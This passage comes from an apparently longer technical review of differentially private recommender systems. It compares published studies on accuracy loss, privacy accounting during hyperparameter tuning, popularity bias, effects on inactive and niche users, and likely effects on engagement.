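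Two other studies used DP-SGD. *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) tested BPR and NeuMF (a version of NCF) on Amazon reviews and on clicks from the online marketplace Etsy. Fang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on film ratings, and the table gives their result for MovieLens 100K.

| Study | Where the noise goes | How the researchers chose settings | Reported loss |
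|---|---|---|---|
| Müllner and colleagues, 2024 | Training data | On data without noise | At least 37% to 57% of recall at ε = 0.1 |
| Parsarad and Wagner | Gradients or training data | Separately for each privacy mechanism | Under 10% of NDCG for NCF with DP-SGD at ε ≈ 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Gradients | Clipping limits from a preliminary training run | About 9% of NDCG for NeuMF and 12% to 14% for BPR at ε = 1 |
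| Fang and colleagues | Gradients | Clipping limit from the exact gradients | 7% of NDCG with budgets of up to 1 |

The NCF results in the second and third rows agree well, but the autoencoder results don't, since Fang and colleagues lost only 7% with the type of model that Parsarad and Wagner found most fragile. Differences in the data and the model could explain this, but so could the privacy accounting. Fang and colleagues' algorithm uses the exact gradients to pick a new clipping limit at each step, and their privacy proof doesn't account for what that choice reveals. Each user also had a randomly chosen budget, so ε = 1 was the maximum, not the typical value. Lowering the maximum from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced recall at 20 from 0.49 to 0.20.

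All four studies define ε for a single interaction or data sample, so a user's full history gets weaker protection. In the 2024 study, an ε of 1 for one film allows an ε of up to 95 for the average history. Private alternating least squares lost 13% of its recall with an ε of 1 covering everything a user did, so far stronger protection can come with a similar percentage loss.

The trust model matters as much as the unit, because local noise gives extra protection against the company but usually reduces accuracy. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) compares mechanisms on one advertising dataset at the same ε. With ε = 1 and a cap of one example, presumably per user, the loss was 34% for randomised response, 12% for DP-SGD and 11% for a hybrid method. With a cap of ten, the losses rose to 82%, 22% and 15%. These relative AUC losses probably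 describe the increase in 1 minus the AUC, as in the earlier Google advertising study, because an 82% fall in the AUC itself would leave a model far worse than guessing. They can't be compared with percentages of recall.

The density of the data also affects the results. After filtering, Parsarad and Wagner's MovieLens data contain 4.2% of all possible user–item pairs, compared with 0.24% for Yelp. MovieLens users average 138 interactions each, and Yelp users average 18. A method that works with MovieLens may have far too little data to overcome the same noise in a shop with a large catalogue.

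Random noise also makes the results of private training vary more from run to run. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) repeated experiments on 11 private training methods for image recognition. They reproduced results consistent with all 11 papers, but only seven methods fully delivered their claimed improvements on other datasets or models. Some of the other four came from papers that had reported a single run. They recommend repeated runs and statistical tests because a lucky draw of noise can make a method look better than it is.

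Parsarad and Wagner repeated each experiment between two and six times. If NDCG varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3% of its value, the difference between two methods, each averaged over two runs, also has a standard deviation of 3%. A gap of 5% could then easily be chance. The reported experiments already took about 64,000 hours of processor time, not counting the search for good settings, and more repeats would have added substantially to that.

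### Tuning uses private data too

Choosing training settings by testing them on users' interactions uses up some of the privacy budget, as it does with private alternating least squares. If Ben's plays change which step size scores best, the company publishes a different model depending on whether he is in the data.

The number of trials can be large. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025), which is not about recommenders, lists six batch sizes, ten basic step sizes and 20 clipping limits, or 1,200 combinations. If a company trained a model with each combination at ε = 1, simple addition would give a total ε of 1,200.

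Random search avoids most of this privacy loss. The company tries a random number of randomly chosen combinations and publishes only the best model. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that if each version is trained with pure differential privacy at ε, and the number of trials is drawn in a suitable way, the total privacy loss is at most 3ε, however many combinations are on the list. To claim ε = 1 after tuning, the company could therefore train each version at ε = 1/3. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) describes another approach, which tests settings against a threshold and incurs only a constant privacy loss if it accepts none.

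Recommender researchers seldom count the privacy lost when they choose settings using the same data. *Federated Semantic Residuals for Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) is unusual in disclosing this omission. Its experiments used a noise-free run on the same data to choose the number of training rounds and the clipping limit. The paper states that its privacy accounting leaves out this run and the earlier choice of settings, so its figures don't establish a privacy bound for the full training procedure.

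The two broad comparisons probably err in opposite directions. Parsarad and Wagner chose the best settings for each mechanism by checking the results against users' real interactions, but didn't count this toward ε, so their private models look somewhat more accurate than they would if it were counted. Müllner and colleagues kept the settings that suited data without noise, so their models may look less accurate than they could be. Their procedure would also be impossible under local differential privacy, because the company would never have the noise-free data.

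Training settings can matter a great deal. Even without noise, LightGCN at first failed to produce personalised recommendations for the grocery data, so Müllner and colleagues had to change its step size and batch size by hand. Retuning a model for noisy data might recover some of the lost recall.

### Does noise favour popular items?

The two comparisons seem to disagree about popularity. Both measure popularity lift, which is the average popularity of a user's recommended items divided by the average popularity of the items in the user's history, minus 1. A lift of 0 means the two averages are equal, and a lift of 1 means the recommended items are twice as popular on average.

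Müllner and colleagues found that noise generally increased the lift. They compared the 20% of users whose histories had the smallest share of popular items ("niche users" in the table) with the 20% whose histories had the largest share ("mainstream users").

| Data and model | Niche users, no noise | Niche users, ε = 1 | Mainstream users, no noise | Mainstream users, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
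| MovieLens, ENMF | 1.09 | 1.37 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.42 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| MovieLens, MultVAE | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Groceries, ENMF | 1.41 | 1.57 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Groceries, LightGCN | 1.83 | 3.10 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| Groceries, MultVAE | 1.39 | 6.04 | 0.23 | 2.03 |

The lift rose more for niche users in every row. In the last row, their recommendations went from 2.4 to seven times as popular as the products they had chosen. With MultVAE on Last.fm, however, the lift for niche listeners fell from 0.72 to 0.19 as ε dropped from 5 to 2, while the lift for mainstream listeners rose from 0.89 to 1.05. Müllner and colleagues point out that MultVAE can recommend many unpopular items on some datasets.

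Parsarad and Wagner found that DP-SGD with a small ε often made the lift negative, meaning that people were recommended items less popular than those they usually chose. NCF was again an exception, with a higher lift than it had without privacy. Local noise barely changed the lift for any model.

A negative lift doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations for people with unusual tastes. A list of random items also has a negative lift, because most of a catalogue is unpopular. In the 2024 MovieLens data, the average film in a user's history had been chosen by about 13% of users, and the average film in the catalogue by under 3%, so random recommendations would have a lift of about −0.8. Parsarad and Wagner acknowledge that the apparent gain in fairness under DP-SGD is an indirect result of lower accuracy.

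A model that loses information about individual tastes can therefore move towards recommending the most popular items or towards recommending items at random, depending partly on how the noise affects popular and obscure items. The next table shows the average number of records the model would receive for two artists under each of three procedures, applied to Last.fm at ε = 0.1.

| Procedure | Artist with 300 listeners | Artist with 4 listeners |
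|---|---|---|
| No noise | 300 | 4 |
| Remove some true records, add none | 157 | 2 |
| Randomise the true records and an equal number of absences (2024 study) | 160, of which 2 false | 4, of which 2 false |
| Randomise every entry | 1,440, of which 1,282 false | 1,425, of which 1,423 false |

Removing records at random leaves the relative popularity of the two artists unchanged. If Parsarad and Wagner did this, it would explain why their local noise had so little effect on popularity. In the 2024 study, the popular artist's data stayed almost clean while half of the obscure artist's records became false. A model trained on such data can still learn who likes the popular artist, so it makes sense that recommendations shifted towards popular items.

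With full randomised response, the two artists would become nearly indistinguishable, because their totals differ by 15 and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 27. The lists might then become more random instead of favouring more popular artists. The 2024 finding may therefore depend on the sampling shortcut, and a test with properly randomised data could produce a different result.

DP-SGD could push recommendations towards popular items or away from them, depending on the amount of noise. With moderate noise, only the vectors of popular items stay informative, which favours those items. With more noise, even these vectors become mostly random, and the lift falls towards that of a random list. This would fit Parsarad and Wagner's results for niche users of NCF and SVD, which show very high lift (above 2.5) at larger privacy budgets, where there is less noise, and negative lift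 at small ones. Other differences between the studies, including the models, the filtering of rare items and the tuning, may also have contributed. Reporting the lift and accuracy of a random list and a most-popular list alongside each private model would help separate these explanations.

### Which users lose most

Yang and colleagues compared the most active 20% of users with everyone else. At ε = 1, active users lost 4% to 5% of their NDCG with BPR, and less active users lost 15% to 17%. With NeuMF, active users lost 4% to 6% and less active users lost 12% to 13%. The less active users already had worse recommendations, so differential privacy widened the gap.

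Inactive users and niche users are different groups. The work on private alternating least squares found that people with few ratings mostly rate popular items, so someone with unusual tastes may well be very active. Parsarad and Wagner found that niche users had the lowest NDCG on both datasets and with both mechanisms. Accuracy for unpopular items was low at every ε they tested, and almost all the improvement from a larger ε came from popular items. Raising ε alone may therefore do little for people who want unpopular items.

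Yang and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called DP-Fair. During training, it clips and adds noise to the gradients of user vectors and item vectors separately, because one set of gradients may be much larger than the other. It then picks ten of each user's top 20 items, maximising the total predicted score while keeping the difference in accuracy between active and inactive users below a limit.

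For BPR on Etsy's home goods at ε = 1, this raised the NDCG of less active users from 0.092 to 0.099, recovering nearly half of what they had lost to privacy. The NDCG of active users fell from 0.144 to 0.136. Average accuracy improved because the less active group is four times as large.

The second stage may break the privacy guarantee. Yang and colleagues say the guarantee still holds because this stage uses only the recommendation lists. But its limit applies to F1, which depends on which recommended items each user chose. The server also needs everyone's history to sort users into the two groups. If it uses private interactions to calculate F1 or sort users, the post-processing rule doesn't apply, and because all users share one limit, Ben's history could affect Ana's list. A live service wouldn't have users' choices when it makes recommendations, so a test that used them would also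 exaggerate the improvement.

Some of the accuracy loss for inactive users may be avoidable without re-ranking. Yang and colleagues add noise to both user and item vectors, and the average user in their home-goods data has only 15 interactions to outweigh that noise. The billboard model would remove the noise from the user vectors, though inactive users would still have little data.

*Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew* (Krichene, Jain and colleagues, 2023) addresses rare items by changing how the system divides each person's influence. In its analysis, the error that noise adds to an item's predictions is proportional to 1/(w²n), where n is the number of people who rated the item and w is the weight of each of those ratings. As in the method with public item features, the sum of the squares of one person's weights cannot exceed a fixed limit.

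Suppose that total is 1, and a group of people have each rated the same two films, one with 10,000 raters overall and one with 100. Equal weights give each film a w² of 0.5, and the error terms are 0.0002 for the popular film and 0.02 for the rare one. The best division makes w² proportional to 1/√n, which gives the popular film 0.09 and the rare one 0.91. The popular film's error term rises more than fivefold but is still only 0.0011, the rare film's falls to 0.011, and their sum falls by 40%.

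The system has to approximate this division because who rated what is private. In tests on two standard recommendation benchmarks, the method clearly improved predictions for rare items and had little effect on popular ones. Unlike DP-Fair's re-ranking, it doesn't require knowing which recommendations people will choose. But it can't create information about items that almost nobody has rated, so public facts about those items remain useful.

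### What the losses might mean for viewing and revenue

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests on previously collected data. A limited search found no live test of a differentially private recommender that reported its effect on engagement or revenue. Laro and colleagues estimated effects on users, creators and advertising revenue, but in offline experiments.

Research on personalisation without differential privacy gives a rough scale for these losses. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of viewing choices from the records of two million Netflix users and used it to predict the effects of replacing Netflix's recommender.

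| Replacement | Predicted fall in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% |
| The most popular titles | 12% |
| Random titles | 16% |

If noise removed all personalisation and left Netflix with a popularity list, the model would predict a loss of about 12%. The loss from private matrix factorisation would probably be between 4% and 12%, as long as it did no worse than the popularity list. These losses are much smaller than the falls in recall in the 2024 study. An offline test counts a hidden film missing from the top ten as a failure, but a real viewer may search for that film or watch something else.

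Even so, Zielnicki and colleagues describe the changes as economically large. Recommendations helped titles of middling popularity most, which appeal to a sizeable but specific group, so the makers of those titles might lose the most. The estimates depend on the statistical model, but its predictions of how people switch between titles correlated well (0.86) with the results of a randomised experiment. The model also measures only short-term engagement, so it would miss subscribers who might leave later because of poor recommendations.

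Diversity matters as well as engagement. In a randomised experiment on Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that more personalised recommendations increased engagement but narrowed the range of what each person consumed and made users' consumption less alike. A private service that recommends more popular items to everyone might reverse some of this by making users' consumption more alike.

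Testing privacy protections on live users creates a further problem, because the experiment also collects private data. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) considers a bookshop that tries different recommendations on each group of readers. If the shop shows each group its best-performing book, an outside tracker gets a clue about the reader's interests. Choosing books at random avoids this, but readers often see a worse book.

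Protecting privacy during evaluation can make the results too vague to use. In *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove*, Xu, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied an evaluator who knows how many people bought each item but can't link purchases to the recommendations people saw. They calculated every performance difference between two recommenders that was consistent with the counts. Even with exact counts, they could identify the better recommender in only 14 of 168 settings in a group of about 20,000 shoppers, and in none of 81 settings in a group of about 100,000. Most of the comparisons they could settle involved a recommender that favours popular items. An evaluator with only these counts might therefore be unable to tell how much personalisation a private recommender had lost.
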